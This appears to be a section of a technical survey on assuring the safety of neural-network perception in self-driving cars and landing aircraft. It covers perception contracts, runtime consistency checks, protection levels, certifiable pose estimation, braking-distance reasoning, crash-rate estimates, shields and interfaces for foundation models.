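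A simpler monitor would only check whether the vehicle is still in its lane, or still satisfies the invariant. Checking the contract can also catch errors that would cause trouble only in conditions that did not occur during the test. Suppose the one-dimensional vehicle is at the left edge, 1, and the network's estimate is 0.45, an error of −0.55. On a dry road, the vehicle corrects half of the estimated distance and ends up at 0.975 even with the worst push to the left. On a wet road, with the same push, it might correct only 40% and end up at 1.02, past the edge. During a dry test, the simpler monitor raises no alarm. A contract written for both surfaces permits errors only down to −0.5 at this position, so checking it reveals the problem even if the test road is dry and there is no wind.

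The check shows that this estimate would be harmless on a wet road, but the network might not produce the same estimate there, because a wet road reflects light and looks different. The argument is more convincing for speed, because a change in speed hardly alters the image.

The stricter check also has a drawback, because it reports errors that did no harm and might never have done any. On a test track, these reports only take up an engineer's time. Few operators would want to run such a site permanently just to support the monitor, because sensors good enough to check the network could replace the network.

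### Comparing measurements with each other

Away from such sites, a program can still check whether several measurements are compatible. Suppose the camera's estimate puts the one-dimensional vehicle between 0 and 1, while a satellite receiver puts it between −1.4 and −0.4. No position satisfies both, so at least one sensor has exceeded its stated error, although the check can't determine which. (The monitor built from TaxiNet's weakest assumption and the guard that inspects its neurons also work without ground truth.)

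Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, apply this idea to a single image. They adapt a test that aircraft use for satellite navigation, in which a receiver with more satellites than it needs checks whether their signals agree. In the camera version, a neural network locates the four corners of a runway and gives an uncertainty for each. The program then works as follows:

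1. It finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners.
2. It calculates where the corners should appear from there, using the runway's known dimensions.
3. It compares these points with the network's, taking the uncertainties into account, and rejects the image if the mismatch is too large to be noise.

Four corners give eight coordinates and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two coordinates are left for the comparison. In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and no aircraft position fits that placement. When Valentin and colleagues introduced the same error into all their validation images, the mismatch clearly separated the faulty results from the ordinary ones.

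The test misses errors that are consistent with each other. If the network shifts all four corners sideways by the same amount, the result almost perfectly matches what a slightly turned aircraft would see. The test also depends on accurate uncertainties. If the network understates them, ordinary errors trigger too many alarms for the system to be usable, and if it overstates them, the test dismisses real faults as noise. Their network was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing its stated uncertainties by about 20% for safety-critical use.

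An image that passes may therefore still contain a fault. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how large the resulting error could be. Their "protection level" has two parts:

protection level = g × λ + k × σ

In the first part of the protection level, λ is the largest mismatch that the test might plausibly miss, and g is the most that one wrong corner can shift the estimate per unit of mismatch. The second part covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate and k is set by the permitted risk. If the protection level exceeds the "alert limit", the largest error the operation can tolerate, the system declares itself unavailable and the aircraft has to rely on other instruments. The alert limit serves as a simple perception contract, and the protection level gives a set of possible true positions,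 calculated mostly from geometry.

These sets can be very large. In a simulation with a runway 50 metres wide, an aircraft 2 kilometres away and a typical corner error of one pixel, the bound on the distance along the approach was more than 700 metres. The bounds on sideways position and height were between 24 and 52 metres. If other instruments supplied the aircraft's orientation, the bounds fell to less than 140 metres along the approach, 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres in height. Using 30 reference points instead of 4 also reduced the bound along the approach, from over 400 metres to under 26 at a distance of 1 kilometre. With only four corners, a system held to sensible alert limits would be unavailable for much of the approach.

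The bounds also depend on how often the network misplaces a corner. Bruvik and colleagues assume a rate of 1 in 10,000 for each corner, independently of the others, because nobody has collected such statistics for neural networks. With four reference points, the method can cover only one wrong corner at a time, and the misplaced runway end affected two. At the assumed rate, about 4 images in 10,000 contain a fault. If one in 40 of those images had two wrong corners, such faults would occur in about 1 image in 100,000, which equals the entire permitted risk.

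A stricter test catches more faults but also rejects more good images. Bruvik and colleagues allow one false alarm per 100,000 tests, which would still mean about one an hour at 30 independent images per second.

### Estimators that certify their own output

Luca Carlone's research group at MIT wants perception algorithms to recognise their own failures. In *TEASER*, Yang, Shi and Carlone (2020) present an algorithm that aligns two sets of 3D points, such as a laser scan and a model of an object, even when more than 99% of the supposed matches are wrong. They call an algorithm certifiable if it either proves how good its solution is or declares failure. Such an algorithm never certifies a bad solution, but it may declare failure on a problem that another algorithm could solve.

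A good solution in this sense is the best fit to the data, which may be far from the ground truth. For example, the best fit to random points gives no information about the object. Yang and colleagues therefore add "estimation contracts", which are conditions on the data under which the best fit is close to the ground truth. Unlike a perception contract, which constrains the error in the output, an estimation contract constrains the input.

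Talak, Peng and Carlone (2022), in *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation*, extend the approach to neural networks. Their system estimates an object's position and orientation from a partial 3D scan. Let φ be a model of the sensor that gives the scan X for an object in pose Z. The solution space contains every pose that could have produced the scan:

S(X) = all poses Z for which φ(Z) = X

The system checks that each estimate lies in S(X), so that it fits the scan, and that S(X) has a diameter smaller than some δ, so that no very different pose fits equally well. The true pose is always in S(X) because it produced the scan. If both checks succeed, the estimate and the true pose are both in a set of diameter less than δ, so the error is less than δ regardless of how the network arrived at its estimate.

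The second check is needed for cases like a baseball cap whose visor is hidden from the sensor. The visible dome fits the scan in many orientations, so an estimate can match the data perfectly and still point the visor the wrong way. The 2023 follow-up, *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training*, checks only whether the estimate fits the scan and the object's outline in the image, so it offers no formal guarantee.

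S(X) is also a preimage, but of the sensor rather than the perception module. It therefore requires no data on the network's errors, so its guarantee is much stronger than that of a learned inverse. It does, however, require φ and an exact model of the object. Geometry provides φ for a depth sensor and a known object, but for a camera facing a runway in any weather, φ would have to be the image model that nobody has been able to validate.

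Certification also reduces the number of usable estimates. When Talak and colleagues applied a network trained in simulation to scans from a real sensor, it performed poorly. They then trained it further on only those of its own outputs that fitted the scan. The share that fitted grew during training and in many cases approached 100%.

### A safe response to an alarm

An alarm only helps if the vehicle can do something safe without the estimate. The plans for Carlone's project include monitors that trigger fail-safe procedures, according to a summary on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems. A landing aircraft can break off the approach and climb away if it has enough height and other instruments to rely on, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway has no equally simple option.

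The fallback also needs room to stop the vehicle, which makes the perception contract stricter. Suppose the one-dimensional vehicle takes two steps to stop after an alarm, and the wind can push it 0.2 metres in each. It may drift 0.4 metres while stopping, so normal driving must keep it within 0.6 metres of the line instead of 1. The tolerable perception error at every position then falls from 0.6 metres to 0.2. A network that met the original contract may violate the new one and trigger alarms.

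## Crowded scenes, end-to-end networks and other learned components

The systems with a safety proof so far estimate a short, fixed list of quantities, such as a sideways distance and an angle. A contract M(x) depends on such a list, and each quantity on it must have an actual value in every image and be measurable. Mitra and colleagues also count a pedestrian's distance and intent among the quantities that networks estimate for control. Distance meets these requirements, but no instrument measures intent.

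On a busy street, an object detector outputs a box for each road user it finds, so the number of boxes changes from frame to frame. To compare the boxes with the ground truth, a program first has to match them to objects, and this can leave some objects without a box (misses) and some boxes without an object (phantoms). A tracker, which links the boxes of successive frames, can also swap the identities of two objects. If it swaps two cars that are side by side, 3 metres apart, both positions are still right, but at 10 frames per second each car appears to have moved sideways at 30 metres per second.

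An engineer can sometimes return to a fixed list by keeping only what the controller needs. For emergency braking, that is the distance to the nearest obstacle in the lane. A missed obstacle can make this distance too large, a phantom one can make it too small, and swapped identities leave it unchanged, so an ordinary error bound covers all three errors. Badithela and colleagues similarly reduced pedestrian detection to whether anyone is there. This approach doesn't work at a junction, where the car needs the speed and path of each approaching vehicle.

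### Braking distance and missed frames

Even for braking, an error bound that holds in every frame is stricter than necessary, because a car can miss a distant obstacle for a few frames and still stop in time. The number of frames it can miss depends on its braking distance. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 30 metres per second and a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, which takes a dry road and very good brakes, the braking distance is 900/20 = 45 metres.

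Suppose the detector can recognise a stationary car from 60 metres away. The difference, 15 metres, is the buffer in which the detector has to succeed at least once. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives the number of frames that are certain to fall within a buffer of r metres at f frames per second:

k = ⌊r·f / v⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here k = 15 × 10 / 30 = 5. One detection in these five frames is enough, so the contract can permit four consecutive misses. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the braking distance is 90 metres, and the detector needs a range of 105 metres to be allowed the same four misses.

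Delays also use up the buffer. If 0.3 seconds pass between the image and the start of braking, the car travels another 9 metres. On the dry road, that leaves 6 metres, or two frames, so the detector can miss the car in only one of them. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) also deducts the error in the position of the detector's box. It then assumes that the frames are independent, in which case a detector that finds 90% of cars misses the car in all five frames once in 100,000 approaches. If the detector misses the same 10% of cars in every frame, it fails in one approach out of ten.

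The same reasoning applies to places the sensors haven't covered yet. *SEAMLiS* (2026) requires a robot exploring an unknown space to observe the edge of the known free area before the remaining path becomes shorter than the robot's braking distance.

### Errors that count in traffic

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed formal rules for safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules define which distances between road users are dangerous and how a car must respond. A perception error is critical for safety only if it changes whether a situation is judged dangerous. The error is a "safety-critical miss" if it makes a dangerous situation look harmless, and a "safety-critical ghost" if it makes a harmless one look dangerous. A ghost matters when it makes the car brake hard for no reason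 with another car close behind.

Under RSS, an estimate is acceptable for ride comfort if the action it leads to is nearly as good in the true situation as the best action. This resembles testing whether an estimate preserves an invariant, with a quality score instead of a safe set. By this criterion, accuracy in metres is a poor requirement. Suppose a car is driving at 30 metres per second and a stopped vehicle is 150 metres ahead. A sideways error of 5 metres is only 3.3% of the distance, but it can shift the vehicle's estimated position from the roadside into the lane, and the car then has to brake at 3 metres per second squared. The paper therefore measures sideways errors in lane widths and errors along the road as a percentage of the distance.

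The target is at most one accident caused by such failures per billion hours. Since nobody can test for that long, the paper proposes three subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p for a miss and for a ghost, and any two fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would, the probability of a wrong vote is at most

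6·c·p²

With c = 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ requires p to be about 1.3 in 100,000, and the paper concludes that around 100,000 examples would be enough to test each subsystem. This conclusion depends on c, which the paper argues is small because bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. That is plausible, but measuring c directly requires counting joint failures, which are so rare that the test would take about as long as the one it was meant to replace.

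Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculate a crash rate from a detector's error rate. In their example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 kilometres per hour. The moving car uses PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in laser scans, at 10 frames per second. A tracker keeps each detected object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Using physics and simulation, they find that the worst point for the moving car to stop braking is 19.65 metres before the stopped car. If the moving car accelerates from there, a crash becomes unavoidable after 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames to cause a crash.

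This count assumes that the tracker is already tracking the stopped car. The modelled approach begins 34.7 metres away. If the detector misses the car from there on, the tracker has no earlier detections to use, and by the same figures a crash is unavoidable after 12 misses.

They then measured how often PointPillars missed the car ahead on recorded street scenes. An approach has at most 55 frames, and they treated any approach with 14 or more misses as a crash, even if the misses were not consecutive:

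| Objects within 40 metres | Frames tested | Car ahead missed | Upper limit at 99% confidence | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| More than 10 | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 490 |

Weighted by how common the two kinds of scene are, the upper limit is about one crash per 10,000 stopped cars. At the assumed spacing of one stopped car every 500 metres, that is one crash in 125 hours of driving at 40 kilometres per hour. Nearly nine-tenths of the limit comes from crowded scenes, although they make up only about 4% of all scenes and PointPillars did slightly better in them. Because there are only 67 crowded test frames, the upper limit for these scenes is far above the measured rate, and more images of crowded streets would probably lower the overall limit considerably.

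Assuming that misses are independent, by contrast, makes the figure more optimistic. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in all later frames. If one stopped car in 1,000 were missed in every frame, the crash rate would be ten times their limit.

Other driving researchers use simpler rules to separate harmful misses from harmless ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) adopts the count of 14 and treats a miss as hazardous only inside a marked region of the image. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which covers an emergency braking system for pedestrians, requires the network to recognise a pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision in less than 4 seconds. To address phantoms, it separately requires the system to reject inputs that don't resemble its training data. This resemblance is easier to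 check while driving than whether a pedestrian is really there, but an ordinary-looking image can also produce a phantom.

### Several vehicles

Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2024), in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, proved a contract-based safety argument for traffic, though only for three cars. The controlled car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane highway, and two others move around it. Goyal and colleagues wrote the contracts by hand:

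- Perception places each car in the correct lane, with an error of at most 2 metres along the road, and never places a car that is ahead behind.
- Control brakes whenever the estimates, minus a 2-metre margin, put a car within the braking distance plus 1 metre.
- The other cars do not cut in so closely that braking can't prevent a crash.

A model checker confirmed within seconds that these contracts together rule out running into a car ahead. (The printed formula for the 2 metres limits only estimates that are too short, whereas the argument needs a limit on estimates that are too long.)

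They then monitored the contracts in CARLA on InterFuser, an existing AI driving system. Its boxes didn't fit a contract about points, because a car can have its centre in one lane and a corner in the next. For the simulations, they again reduced the scene to a single distance, this time to the nearest corner of any box in the lane. Of the 288 runs, 62 ended in a crash. InterFuser violated the perception contract in 169 runs, and in 58 cases it did so in the last dangerous stretch before a crash.

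In all but one of the 62 crashes, the car was already too close to stop when the dangerous stretch began. Correct estimates from then on would have come too late for braking to help, so these figures don't mean that perception caused 58 crashes. Other cars often cut in closely, violating the third contract. InterFuser also detects nothing beyond 20 metres. At the assumed deceleration of 4.6 metres per second squared, a car can stop within 20 metres only from speeds up to about 49 kilometres per hour, so the detection range would be too short on a fast road.

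Vehicles that fly in formation are an easier case, because each has known neighbours. In *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control*, Hsieh, Koh and colleagues (2022) fit a contract to a vehicle's estimates of other vehicles' positions, using samples from different states, surroundings and weather. Because the errors grow with distance, they divide the space around a vehicle into cells that get larger further out, and the controller uses only the cell that the estimate falls in. If the cell borders were at 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres, for example, any estimate between 4 and 8 metres would place a neighbour 6 metres away in the correct cell. They use an existing theorem about agents that coordinate with rounded values to prove that the vehicles converge to the intended formation.

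The proof extends contracts to several vehicles, but the evidence for conformance to those contracts still comes from a sample. The neighbouring vehicles must also remain visible. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) includes visibility in the safety requirement for robots that follow one another, by keeping each leader within its follower's camera range and field of view.

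### Networks that output actions

An end-to-end network turns images directly into steering and braking commands. It has no estimate to compare with the ground truth, so the usual perception contract doesn't apply. An engineer can still write a requirement for the command. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the network directly chooses a move of u metres to the right. With a sideways push of up to 0.2 metres, the vehicle stays within its limits exactly when

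x − 0.8 ≤ u ≤ x + 0.8

A tester who knows the true position x can check this on labelled images, just as for a perception contract. But the engineer can no longer separate the causes of a failure. For instance, the test that traced TaxiNet's failures to perception worked by replacing the position estimates, and an end-to-end network produces no estimates to replace. The evidence is also harder to reuse. If the vehicle gets new brakes, the safe commands change and an end-to-end network may need retraining, whereas tests of a separate perception module remain valid for the states they cover.

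Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue for keeping explicit interfaces because safety requirements concern objects and distances, which they want systems to represent in a form that other software can check. In their 2021 overview, Fremont and colleagues likewise expected that verifying complex learned perception would require contracts and abstractions for the separate components.

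The argument for giving up the interface is better performance. A list of boxes leaves out details that could improve a decision, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone, while a network trained as a whole on driving can use any detail that helps. A developer who chooses such a network has to verify its actions, either in advance or while the system runs.

Safety has been proved in advance only for small cases. One is Santa Cruz and Shoukry's landing network, which turns simple runway images into pitch commands. Mitra and colleagues describe another, in which the tool Verisig proved the safety of simulated racing cars whose networks steer directly from laser readings. Verisig has not scaled to the convolutional networks that usually process camera images. Other tools can handle these networks, but they still need a model of the camera.

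At run time, a "shield" can block commands that might lead to an unsafe state. The network can be of any size, because the shield checks only its output. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) checks every command to a vehicle without a camera against the set of states the vehicle could reach. But a shield needs the positions of the vehicle and the obstacles. According to Mitra and colleagues, shield designs usually assume direct access to the true state. A version for camera images assumes an object detector with a known maximum error, so the perception contract applies to that detector instead of the driving network. This can still be an advantage, because the shield may need only the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a radar can measure.

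One line of research tries to avoid state estimates. LOCUS learns a barrier function, the kind of function that safety filters use, directly over laser readings. It has to predict the next reading to determine whether a command is safe. Its successor uses camera images instead and predicts the next image with a neural model that renders the scene from new positions. The safety condition does not yet account for the difference between the rendered images and what the camera would record.

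### Neural controllers and foundation models

A neural controller that receives a few numbers avoids the specification problem of perception networks. Suppose a network replaces the rule "correct half the estimated distance" in the one-dimensional example, and perception errors are at most 0.6 metres. If the estimate is 0, the vehicle is between −0.6 and 0.6, and the network may move it by at most 0.2 metres in either direction. If the estimate is 1, any move between 0.2 and 1.2 metres to the right is safe. A network verifier can check this contract for all estimates without any images.

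Such proofs are established. Zheng and colleagues cite a verified emergency-braking controller trained by reinforcement learning, and a regular competition compares tools for this kind of problem. A system with a camera still needs separate evidence of conformance.

Contracts can also help find faults in larger learned components. InterFuser contains a planner that predicts how far the car can drive without a collision. Goyal and colleagues required this distance to indicate danger whenever the estimated positions did. The planner violated the contract in 123 of the 288 runs, mostly when another car was only partly in the lane. This is a test result, and nobody has proved that the planner meets its contract in any range of conditions. Mitra and colleagues doubt that people can easily hand-write contracts that are strong enough for safety and simple enough for current verifiers.

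Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data, such as language models that also accept images. They are a harder case because their outputs can be descriptions or plans instead of numbers. Zheng and colleagues offer an untested research agenda for these models. They consider full verification of general-purpose models technically far off, so they propose surrounding them with explicit interfaces, contracts and run-time monitors, and switching to a simpler, verified controller when an assumption fails. Foundation models may also suggest contracts, but an independent tool has to check those contracts where possible.

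Their main warning is that contracts do not fit together if the components interpret the same data differently. Suppose a perception module measures distances from the camera, but the controller treats them as distances from the front bumper, which is 2 metres further forward. Both components can meet their contracts, and the car will still stop 2 metres too late. An interface therefore has to specify units, coordinate systems, the time each value refers to and how to report that something is unknown.

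A shared format doesn't guarantee correct content. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a scene graph, a list of objects and their relations, that omits a pedestrian. A planner can reason correctly from this graph and still drive into the pedestrian. They propose interfaces that attach evidence to each statement, including its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid, but the theory for combining such evidence doesn't exist yet. Some outputs also lack a clear ground truth. An instrument can measure the distance to a landing pad, but whether a field is "a safe landing site" depends on the aircraft, the wind and who might walk across it. Someone has to define what counts as safe in these terms before a contract can refer to it.
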